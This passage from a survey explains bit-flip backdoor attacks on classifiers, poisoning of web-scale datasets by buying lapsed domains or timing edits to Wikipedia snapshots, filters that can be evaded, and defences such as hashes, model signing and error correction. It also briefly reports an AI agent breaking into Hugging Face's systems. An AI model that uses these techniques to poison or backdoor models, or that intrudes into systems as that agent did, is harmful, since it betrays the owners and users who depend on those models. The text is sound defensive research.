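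In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the hardware that runs most large classifiers. They tested four sections of memory on each of three cards, for about 30 hours per section. They found eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They then tried four of the flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed a weight's top exponent bit and reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08% after one of these flips. The other two flips changed bits in the fraction part of a weight and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

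These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different, randomly chosen weight. With one of the flips, though, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The attacker did not need to know the weights, but had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. None of the flips Lin and colleagues found could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. An owner would notice a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong, so this is an attack on availability.

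### Backdoors from bit flips

A backdoor must leave the model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, so the attacker has to choose more carefully which bits to change. *TBT* (2019) describes its attack as the first to plant a backdoor by changing a small number of weights after a model has gone into use. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier work for relying on often unrealistic software simulations, and carried out such an attack on actual hardware.

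The number of flips matters because weak cells are rare. Memory is divided into pages of 32,768 bits, and the attacker has to place a page of weights on a page of memory that has a weak cell in the right position. Suppose one gigabyte of memory contains 10,000 cells that can flip from 0 to 1, scattered at random. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at a given position is about 26%, so an attacker with a dozen suitable weights will probably find a match. The chance that at least one page has weak cells at two given positions is about one in three million.

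*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack that needs to flip only one bit. It targets models with 32-bit weights, which have eight exponent bits. Most weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.75 would turn it into about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and wreck the model. OneFlip instead searches the final layer for positive weights that would rise to between 1 and 2 if a different exponent bit were flipped, for example from 0.75 to 1.5.

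That change is too small to act as a backdoor without a trigger. The weight connects an internal neuron to the class the attacker wants, and it adds the weight times the neuron's output to that class's score. On an ordinary input, the neuron might output 0.1, so the flip raises the contribution from 0.075 to 0.15, which hardly matters. The attacker therefore calculates a trigger that drives the neuron's output up to 10. The contribution then becomes 15, and the neuron adds less to the other classes' scores because its connections to them have smaller weights. OneFlip chooses the bit before designing the trigger, whereas earlier methods usually fixed the trigger first and searched for bits to match it.

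Across four image datasets, the attack averaged a 99.6% success rate and a 0.06 percentage point drop in clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues adapted *TBT* to the same 32-bit models, it needed more than 2,000 flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-flip backdoor for quantized models as well. Flips can also target the software that runs a network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked the running code this way in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* and report that known defences missed the attack because they check the model.

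### What happens on real memory

Hammering a page tends to flip all its weak cells, including ones the attacker doesn't want to change. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three memory modules from different makers and found that between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages had cells that flipped. When they repeated OneFlip on these modules and counted every flip, the attack did much worse than in the original tests. Against a ResNet-20 image classifier, its success rates on the two more vulnerable modules were 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 77.7% and 64.2%, respectively. With the larger VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module.

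Roy and colleagues compared OneFlip with their own attack, using the same trigger size and position for both. This may have put OneFlip at a disadvantage, because it normally optimises the shape of its trigger. That disadvantage does not as easily explain the loss of clean accuracy, since clean images contain no trigger.

Their own attack, ROBBIN, starts from the memory instead of the model. The attacker first records every bit flip that hammering causes on each weak page of memory. A search program then simulates placing different pages of weights on those memory pages, and keeps the placements that most improve the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy too far. ROBBIN succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%. It uses far more flips than OneFlip, but the search has already taken their side effects into account.

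Much of that success comes from the trigger alone. The trigger covers about a tenth of the image, and the attacker optimises it to push inputs towards the chosen class. On an untampered ResNet-20, the trigger succeeded 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. On the same memory module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. The attack is therefore partly evasion, and the same may be true of OneFlip, because in the example above its trigger would add 7.5 to the chosen class's score even without the flip.

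*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) uses ROBBIN's method on a computer whose graphics processor and central processor share main memory. A program on the central processor corrupts the weights that the graphics processor then uses. The paper tests three networks on CIFAR-10, each with two kinds of weights.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Bit flips |
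|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% | 70 |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 319 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 1,513 |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 359 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 496 |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 1,701 |

The average success rate was 88.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 86.3%, down from about 92.4% before the attack. An owner who measured the running model's accuracy could notice a drop of that size, especially the 11-point drop in the 32-bit ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the trigger worked without the flips, so it is unclear how much the changed weights contributed.

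Testing a fresh copy of the model would not reveal the backdoor, because the flips exist only in memory and disappear when the owner reloads the weights from disk. The attacker therefore loses the backdoor at every reload. Owners could also keep weights off weak pages. On one module, Roy and colleagues found that this restored clean accuracy to about 91% and reduced the attack's success rate to that of the trigger alone. However, it leaves the weak pages unused, which would have been more than half of the total memory on their most vulnerable module.

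### How realistic the flip attacks are

The backdoor attacks all require the attacker to run a program on the machine that holds the model. They also assume that the attacker knows the weights and has already mapped the machine's weak memory cells. Knowing the weights is a fair assumption when the owner uses a published model unchanged, but much less so when the owner has retrained it privately. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the weights. GPUHammer's random flips show that an attacker who only wants to destroy accuracy may not need to know them either.

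BridgeHammer also assumes that the attacker can pause the victim's program twice while it is loading the model, once to move the weights and once to flip the bits. On Linux, a program without administrator rights can normally pause only programs that run under the same user account. An attacker with that much access might have easier ways to tamper with the model. Wang and colleagues tested only one Intel computer and leave other platforms to future work.

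The share of computers with suitable memory is uncertain. The OneFlip researchers claim on a web page, *What Are the Prerequisites?*, that most DDR3 and DDR4 memory now in use is susceptible and that attackers could find reliable flips on billions of devices. The largest field study, *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower rate. Volunteers ran an automated test and sent in results from 822 computers, of which 93 (11.3%) showed any bit flips. Earlier laboratory studies found flips in 18% to 100% of the memory modules they tested.

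The 11.3% could underestimate or overestimate the risk. About half of the test runs without flips failed because the software could not work out the memory layout, and a skilled attacker might do better on a particular machine. But the tools that worked on DDR4 relied on a memory setting that ordinary users' computers typically lack and that takes administrator rights to enable. Heckel and colleagues also counted any flip, while a backdoor needs flips in useful places. Error-correcting memory makes the attacks harder still, although Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, mounted Rowhammer attacks on servers that have it.

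Johnivan's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (2025) reported that, when OneFlip appeared, nobody had yet seen it used outside research. Attackers who can flip bits may also have more valuable uses for that ability than causing misclassification. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes newer attacks that flip bits on a graphics card to gain read and write access to all of the host computer's main memory. An attacker with that access could overwrite weights there directly, without having to find a weak memory cell in the right place.

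## Checking where data and weights came from and whether they were altered

Most poisoning experiments begin with the attacker's examples already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get such examples into large public datasets. Neither requires much money or any contact with the people who build the datasets.

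### Web addresses that change hands

Image datasets are often too large to distribute as files, and copyright or privacy law may forbid it. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and every user downloads the images from the original sites. Someone who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever those sites are serving, which may differ from what the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

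An attacker can legally take over some of the addresses. Website owners have to keep renewing their domain names, and when one lapses, anyone can buy it and decide what every image address under it serves. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was on lapsed domains and how much of it an attacker could buy for $1,000. The table gives their results for six datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
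|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, but a new one can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. For LAION-400M, an attacker could have controlled 0.01%, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

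To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, which would suggest that someone had already tried the attack. They found only a speculator showing advertisements, though in the larger dataset they inspected just a sample of the domains with changed images.

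Someone who buys a domain can change its images but not their captions, which stay in the published list. An attacker therefore has to find addresses whose captions already name the desired class. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training an image–caption model on it. Used as a classifier, the model gave the target image the attacker's label 60% of the time, though the test covered only ten classes. The addresses used in this test would have cost at most $1,000. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

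### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second route is through sites that anyone can edit. Developers who train on Wikipedia download a snapshot of it, and Wikipedia starts a new snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the malicious text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

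The program copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can use earlier snapshots to predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Volunteers make about 32% of their corrections more than an hour after the edit. The researchers estimated from these figures that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

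The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates. The estimates cover how much altered text would get into the snapshot, but not how that text would affect a model. Most models trained on Wikipedia are also language models rather than classifiers.

Wikipedia could make the attack much harder by copying articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit would have only about a 10% chance of being live when its article is copied. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators would catch 90% of malicious edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation,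 which hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process.

### How well documented the real incidents are

The Gmail and VirusTotal incidents mentioned at the start took a more direct route, because both services learn from what users send them. There is good evidence that the Gmail attacks happened. NIST's taxonomy describes mass emails around 2016. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) gives a first-hand account from Google of a different method, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figure for the spam that got through as a result, so their effect is not well established.

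Bursztein recommends running a retrained filter alongside the old filter on the same traffic before making the switch, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of trusted examples. He also recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can supply.

There is much less evidence for the VirusTotal case. According to the vulnerability database AVID (2023), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time and shared 74% to 98% of their code, and the researchers found that the uploader had produced them with a program that automatically rewrites code. Some did not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

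The case study cites no technical report, doesn't identify the uploader, and doesn't measure whether any classifier made more mistakes afterwards. Someone testing whether rewritten malware would escape detection could have left the same traces, so the intent to poison is an inference. PromptRiskDB, which republishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still lists the case as a real incident from 2020, but lists split-view poisoning as an exercise.

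### Hashes and signatures

A user can detect a swapped image by comparing its cryptographic hash with a recorded hash of the original. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which programs write as 64 characters. Changing a single letter changes the whole hash, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

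To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer computes each image's hash and publishes it beside the web address. The user's download program computes the hash of the image it receives and discards the image if the hashes differ. The maintainer has to compute the hash when collecting the image. Hashes computed on COYO-700M's release date would have matched whatever was then on the domains that had already lapsed, even if an attacker had replaced the original images.

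Hashes alone do not help if an attacker can replace the published list, because the attacker can replace the hashes too. A digital signature closes this gap:

1. The signer creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The signer computes the file's hash h, uses the private key to turn it into a signature s, and publishes s with the file.
3. The receiver computes the hash of the file that arrived, uses the public key to recover h from s, and checks that the two match.

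In RSA, one of the standard methods, the public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and the private key is a number d. The two calculations are

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad h = s^{e} \bmod n$$

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and a file whose hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and publishes 16 as the signature. The receiver computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the check fails. To produce a valid signature for the altered file, the attacker would need d. Anyone can work out d from the factors of 33, but a typical real n has more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor it in a reasonable time.

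The receiver still has to know whose public key it is, because the signature check will succeed if an attacker replaces the file, the signature and the key together. Organisations therefore use certificates, in which a party the receiver already trusts signs a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name.

### Why many harmless images fail the check

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets in their original study (two Conceptual Captions sets and four LAION sets) began to include SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper came without hashes. Hashes also help only if users check them, and nearly all the download programs that people had written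 for PubFig and another face dataset ignored the hashes those sets already included.

Checking hashes can also discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images that Conceptual Captions 3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize, crop and compress images, and any of these changes produces a new hash. A user who enforced the check would discard 1.8 million available images, probably almost all of them harmless, and keep a third of the original dataset.

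A perceptual hash tolerates small edits better, because slight changes to an image barely change its hash. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them for security, since an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Clean-label attacks also need only small pixel changes, which perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate.

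Some datasets have no trusted original to compare against. Common Crawl repeatedly copies a large part of the web, and many pages change between copies for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but users would lose every genuine image that appears on only one.

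### Signing models

Weights are easier to check than web images, because a published model file should not change. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these checks, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights and the configuration. The signing program lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so altering any file makes the check fail. The signature is a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model.

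The format accepts several kinds of key. Companies that already issue certificates to their staff can keep using them. A developer without such a system can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as email, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures made by somebody else. The receiver specifies which account should have signed the model. The format also allows self-signed certificates, but these prove little to a stranger because anyone can create one in any name.

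Adoption is still partial. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its catalogue of models and software. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the format as integrated into both NGC and Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, but HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says the two are "actively adopting" it. The signing tool's developers also had Hugging Face, the best-known public model hub, in mind. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs check signatures when a model arrives and sign any model that has none. The tool is at an early stage, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, is labelled "alpha".

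A signature that the hub adds proves less than one from the developer. It cannot reveal changes made between training and upload, and OpenSSF points out that hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one the developer meant to train. The developer's signature also protects better if someone breaks into the hub, because an intruder who replaced a model could not sign it with the developer's key. In July 2026 an AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's production systems by using a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

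### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the training was clean. A dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned images. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as detecting tampering that happens after training.

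A model's signature also stays valid after a newer version is released. If a developer discovers a backdoor and releases a corrected model, an attacker can still offer customers the earlier version with its genuine signature, and customers who don't check which version is current may accept it. A signature is trustworthy only if the signer keeps control of the private key or account used to create it.

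A fuller provenance record would help with some of this. Maruseac and colleagues plan to work with an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add details such as the training data sources and the hardware to the format. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes stages by which organisations can adopt signing. The developer would sign the record, so a customer could verify who made it but not that it was true. The record would be most useful after someone discovers a problem. For example, if an attacker turned out to have bought a domain, developers could look up which of their models had trained on images from it.

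### Weights in memory

The signature check happens when the owner loads the file, so it cannot catch a bit flip in memory afterward. Such a flip can ruin a classifier or complete a backdoor, as the previous section described.

Error-correcting memory repairs many such flips automatically. A common design stores eight check bits with every 64 data bits. Most of the check bits record whether a certain selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flip disturbs a combination of check bits unique to its position, so the hardware can locate and restore the flipped bit. The hardware can detect two flips in the same block but can't repair them. Three flips can look exactly like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and reports nothing wrong.

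Error correction would undo OneFlip's single change and probably most of the 1,701 flips that BridgeHammer used on the 32-bit ResNet-50. That model's weights fill about 12 million blocks, so if the flips were scattered at random, the chance that at least two would share a block is about 12%. An attacker who plans for error correction has to find blocks with at least three weak cells in useful positions, which are much rarer. Still, Kamadan and colleagues' attacks on servers with error-correcting memory show that the protection has limits.

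In response to GPUHammer, NVIDIA issued a security notice in July 2025 recommending that users turn on error correction, which it said is on by default in its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre processors. Lin and colleagues found only single-bit flips, which error correction would have repaired. They reported that, on the A6000 card, error correction slows machine-learning models by up to 10% and reduces usable memory by 6.25%. Someone who rents a card from a cloud company may have to ask whether error correction is on.

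Software can check the weights as well. The simplest method divides them into groups and stores a checksum for each, such as the sum of the weights:

$$C = \sum_{i} w_i \bmod 256$$

For a group of 8-bit weights with the values 12, 70, −7 and 5, C is 80. If an attacker flips the bit worth 64 in the first weight, the 12 becomes 76 and the sum rises to 144, which no longer matches C. If the attacker also flips that bit in the second weight, the 70 becomes 6 and the sum returns to 80, so the check misses both changes. A plain sum always catches a single flip but can miss pairs that cancel.

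*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with less overhead. It stores only two bits per group, chosen to detect flips in the most significant bit of a weight, and forms each group from weights scattered across a layer. In a test with an ImageNet classifier, it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips made by an attack designed to destroy accuracy. It then set all the weights in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. In simulation, the checks added less than 1% to classification time. But two bits have only four possible values, so smaller changes can easily leave them unchanged. This is a bigger problem with backdoors, whose designers may prefer flips that barely affect ordinary inputs.

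A cryptographic hash of the weights in memory would reveal any flipped bit, but takes longer. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 94 megabytes of a 32-bit ResNet-50 takes about a tenth of a second, many times longer than a modern graphics card needs to classify one image. An owner could run the check every few minutes and reload the weights from a verified file if it failed, but the classifier might still give wrong answers between checks. Like the other checks on weights, a hash would miss flipped bits in the program that runs the network.

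### What governments expect

Official guidance, which is not legally binding, now recommends most of these measures for data. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to record where data came from, use hashes to check that it has not changed in storage or transit, and have trusted parties sign any revisions. It discusses both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks and recommends attaching a hash to each image that a published list of addresses points to. It also advises customers who use models trained by someone else to seek a formal assurance that the training data contained no known compromised material, though such an assurance covers only what the supplier has discovered.

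Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. They must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and evasion. The article does not specify any techniques. A provider could use hashes and signatures to help comply, but these would not prevent evasion or detect data that was poisoned before it was hashed.

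The duty does not yet apply. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

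## Filtering suspicious examples before training

An owner who can't rely on hashes or the data's source can still examine the data and discard whatever looks wrong. Researchers call this data sanitisation.

All such filters assume that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the usual intuition for this, which is that poisoned data that looked just like the clean data would hardly change the model, so the attacker has to place it away from the clean data. Filters differ in where they check for this difference.

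### Measuring the damage each example does

The paper that introduced the dictionary attack on SpamBayes also proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The owner trains one model with a candidate example and one without it, then compares their accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. If the candidate lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the owner rejects it.

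Suppose the validation set for the two-average classifier contains a B item at 6. One poisoned point at 30 labelled A moves the boundary from 5 to about 6.4, so the classifier gets that item wrong and RONI rejects the point. A poisoned point at 6, also labelled A, moves the boundary only to about 5.3 and passes. An attacker can submit many such points, and each one passes if the owner tests it alone against the original data.

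RONI works well against the dictionary attack because a single email containing thousands of words noticeably lowers the filter's accuracy. It is much weaker against targeted poisoning and backdoors, which can leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. It also requires a training run for each example, which is practical for a spam filter but not for a large network.

The validation set has to be clean as well. In *Poison is Not Traceless*, Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023) point out that an owner who takes training and validation data from the same source often has no data known to be clean. Their method, DIVA, doesn't need any. It uses statistical properties of the dataset to predict how accurate a classifier trained on it would be on clean data, and flags the dataset if the classifier's accuracy on the dataset itself is much higher than that prediction. DIVA can detect that a dataset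 is poisoned but can't identify which examples to remove, and they tested it only on label flipping.

### Distance and neighbours

A simpler filter removes examples that lie far from the average of their class. Without a filter, two points at 30 labelled A were enough to make the two-average classifier assign the item at 7 to A. Now suppose the owner removes every point labelled A that is more than 6 from A's trusted average of 0. The best position left to the attacker is 6. To move the boundary past 7, the attacker must raise A's average above 4, and k points at 6 do this when

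$$\frac{6k}{10+k} > 4, \quad \text{that is, when } k > 20$$

The attacker therefore needs 21 points instead of 2, but the attack can still succeed. A limit of 4 would prevent it, because no number of points at 4 can raise the average above 4, but it would also remove every genuine A item beyond that limit.

The filter depends on an average the owner can trust. If the owner calculates it from the poisoned data, seven points at 10 are enough to raise A's average to about 4.1. Those points are then only 5.9 away from the average, so the filter keeps them.

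For images, filters usually measure distance between internal representations instead of pixels. Even so, a distance filter found only 395 of 800 feature-collision images in tests by Peri and colleagues. Their own filter, Deep k-NN, looks at labels too:

1. Compute the internal representation of every training example.
2. For each example, find the k others whose representations are closest.
3. Take the most common label among those neighbours.
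4. Remove the example if its own label is different.

A feature-collision image that looks like a dog but has the representation of a fish can be detected because its label differs from those of the fish images nearest to it in feature space. Deep k-NN found 799 of the 800 feature-collision images and removed 0.6% of the clean ones. Against Zhu's attack, it found all 510 poisoned images and removed 4.3% of the clean ones.

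If k is too small, a tight group of poisoned images can outvote the genuine images around them. Peri and colleagues reason that k should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. The owner doesn't know that number, so they recommend setting k between one and two times the number of examples in a class. If k is much larger, the vote includes images from neighbouring classes, and the filter removes good data. If the attacked class is small, it may not have enough members to outvote the poisoned images, so they suggest duplicating its examples before filtering.

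In a later test, reported in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found that Deep k-NN caught far fewer poisoned images, averaging only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision images, depending on how far the attacker could change the pixels. Peri and colleagues had kept only sets of poisoned images that succeeded without a filter, whereas the attack succeeded in only 15% to 35% of Han and colleagues' unfiltered trials. Many of the missed images may never have got close to the target, and those were probably harmless.

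### When poisoned examples are rare

A filter with a high detection rate can still reject far more clean examples than poisoned ones when poisoned examples are rare. For example, if a training set has a million examples, 250 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones removes about 237 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. It leaves about 12 poisoned examples in place. Only about one in 43 flagged examples is poisoned, so checking them by hand would be slow and discouraging.

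When a filter for unusual examples removes 1% of the clean data, it tends to remove rare cases, whose loss hurts the model most. Losing a random 1% would hardly hurt most models.

An attack that needs 250 poisoned examples will fail if only 12 remain after filtering, but Feng and colleagues' backdoor worked with five images. An attacker who knows the detection rate can also send 5,000 poisoned examples instead of 250, so that about 250 remain after filtering, provided that the larger number doesn't make them easier to spot.

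### Looking for a second group inside a class

In a backdoor attack, some images labelled "bird" may really be aeroplanes with a trigger added. The "bird" class then contains two groups, which the network may represent differently. Activation clustering divides the network's internal representations of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. Any class can be divided in two (birds in flight and birds on branches, for example), so a split alone is poor evidence of an attack.

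Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a finer measure. The owner trains a network on all the data, including any poison, and computes the representation r_i of every example in a class. After subtracting the class average r̄, the owner finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most. Each example's score is the square of its projection on that direction:

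$$\tau_i = \big( (r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The owner estimates how many examples the attacker could have added, then removes 1.5 times that many, taking those with the highest scores. The owner then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method works only if the poisoned examples cause more variation than anything else in the class. If they make up a share ε of the class and the two groups' averages are a distance d apart, the gap contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)d² along the line that joins the averages. Suppose a class has 100 images, d = 10, and the clean images differ mainly in background, with a variance of 3, and not at all along the trigger's direction. Five poisoned images contribute 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, more than the background's 3, so v points along the trigger's direction. Each poisoned image then scores about 90 and each clean image 0.25. A single poisoned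 image would contribute only 0.99, so v would point along the background variation and the filter would remove images with unusual backgrounds.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small triggers to a class of 5,000. Before filtering, the backdoors in their main results worked 74% to 99.9% of the time. After filtering, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for an untampered network. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, though in one case it left 57 of 250. It did not work on raw pixels, because poisoned and clean images separate only after a trained network has amplified the trigger. The network amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label.

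They also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison, but it did not. Poison is harder to find in the training data of malware detectors, because harmless programs vary so much that Severi and colleagues' poisoned files did not stand out.

Attackers can also avoid creating a second group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose representations were barely separated from those of the target class. The researchers applied the filter only to the class that contained the poisoned images, and it flagged 135 images where 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, and at best it caught almost half.

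### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues designed attacks on linear classifiers to evade five filters at once. The filters removed points far from their class average, points far from it along the line between the two class averages, points with a high loss, points outside the main directions of variation in the data, and points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

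| Dataset | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples added | Error before | Error after, despite filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |

Koh and colleagues got past the filters in two ways. One was to put the poisoned points close together. A single point far from everything else stands out, but several such points are one another's nearest neighbours. Training is also more likely to fit a group than a lone point, so the group's loss is low. They prove that, for common linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker can do as much damage with only two distinct points, one per class, as with more, provided the filter's limits stay fixed. Adding a little random noise to the repeated points stops the owner from removing them by deleting duplicates. Without this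 grouping, one of their attacks could not push the Enron error above 11% against two of the filters.

The other approach was to treat the filter's limits as part of the optimisation problem, as the attacker who chose 21 points at 6 did. In the fastest version, the attacker first picks "decoy" weights that do badly on the test data but fit the training data well, then looks for points the filter allows that would lead training to those weights. On the Enron data, this reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while an attack that adjusted the points step by step took 286 minutes.

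These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When they did not know the test data, the strongest attack still produced a 19.0% error on Enron, compared with 23.7% when they did. Results on images were weaker. On ten-class MNIST, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% against the high-loss filter, and the attacks had even less effect on two smaller image tasks. The work therefore does not show that every filter fails on every dataset. However, the same filters had defeated all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which took filtering into account. An owner who tested the filters only against those attacks would have greatly overestimated their protection.

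### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Better filters may not solve the problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making further assumptions. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels, so every poisoned image was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. A network trained on these data tended to classify any image with an added hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a network classify it as a tennis ball even when nobody had tampered with the training data. In the data alone, the hat and the tennis ball are the same kind of thing, a pattern that goes with a label.

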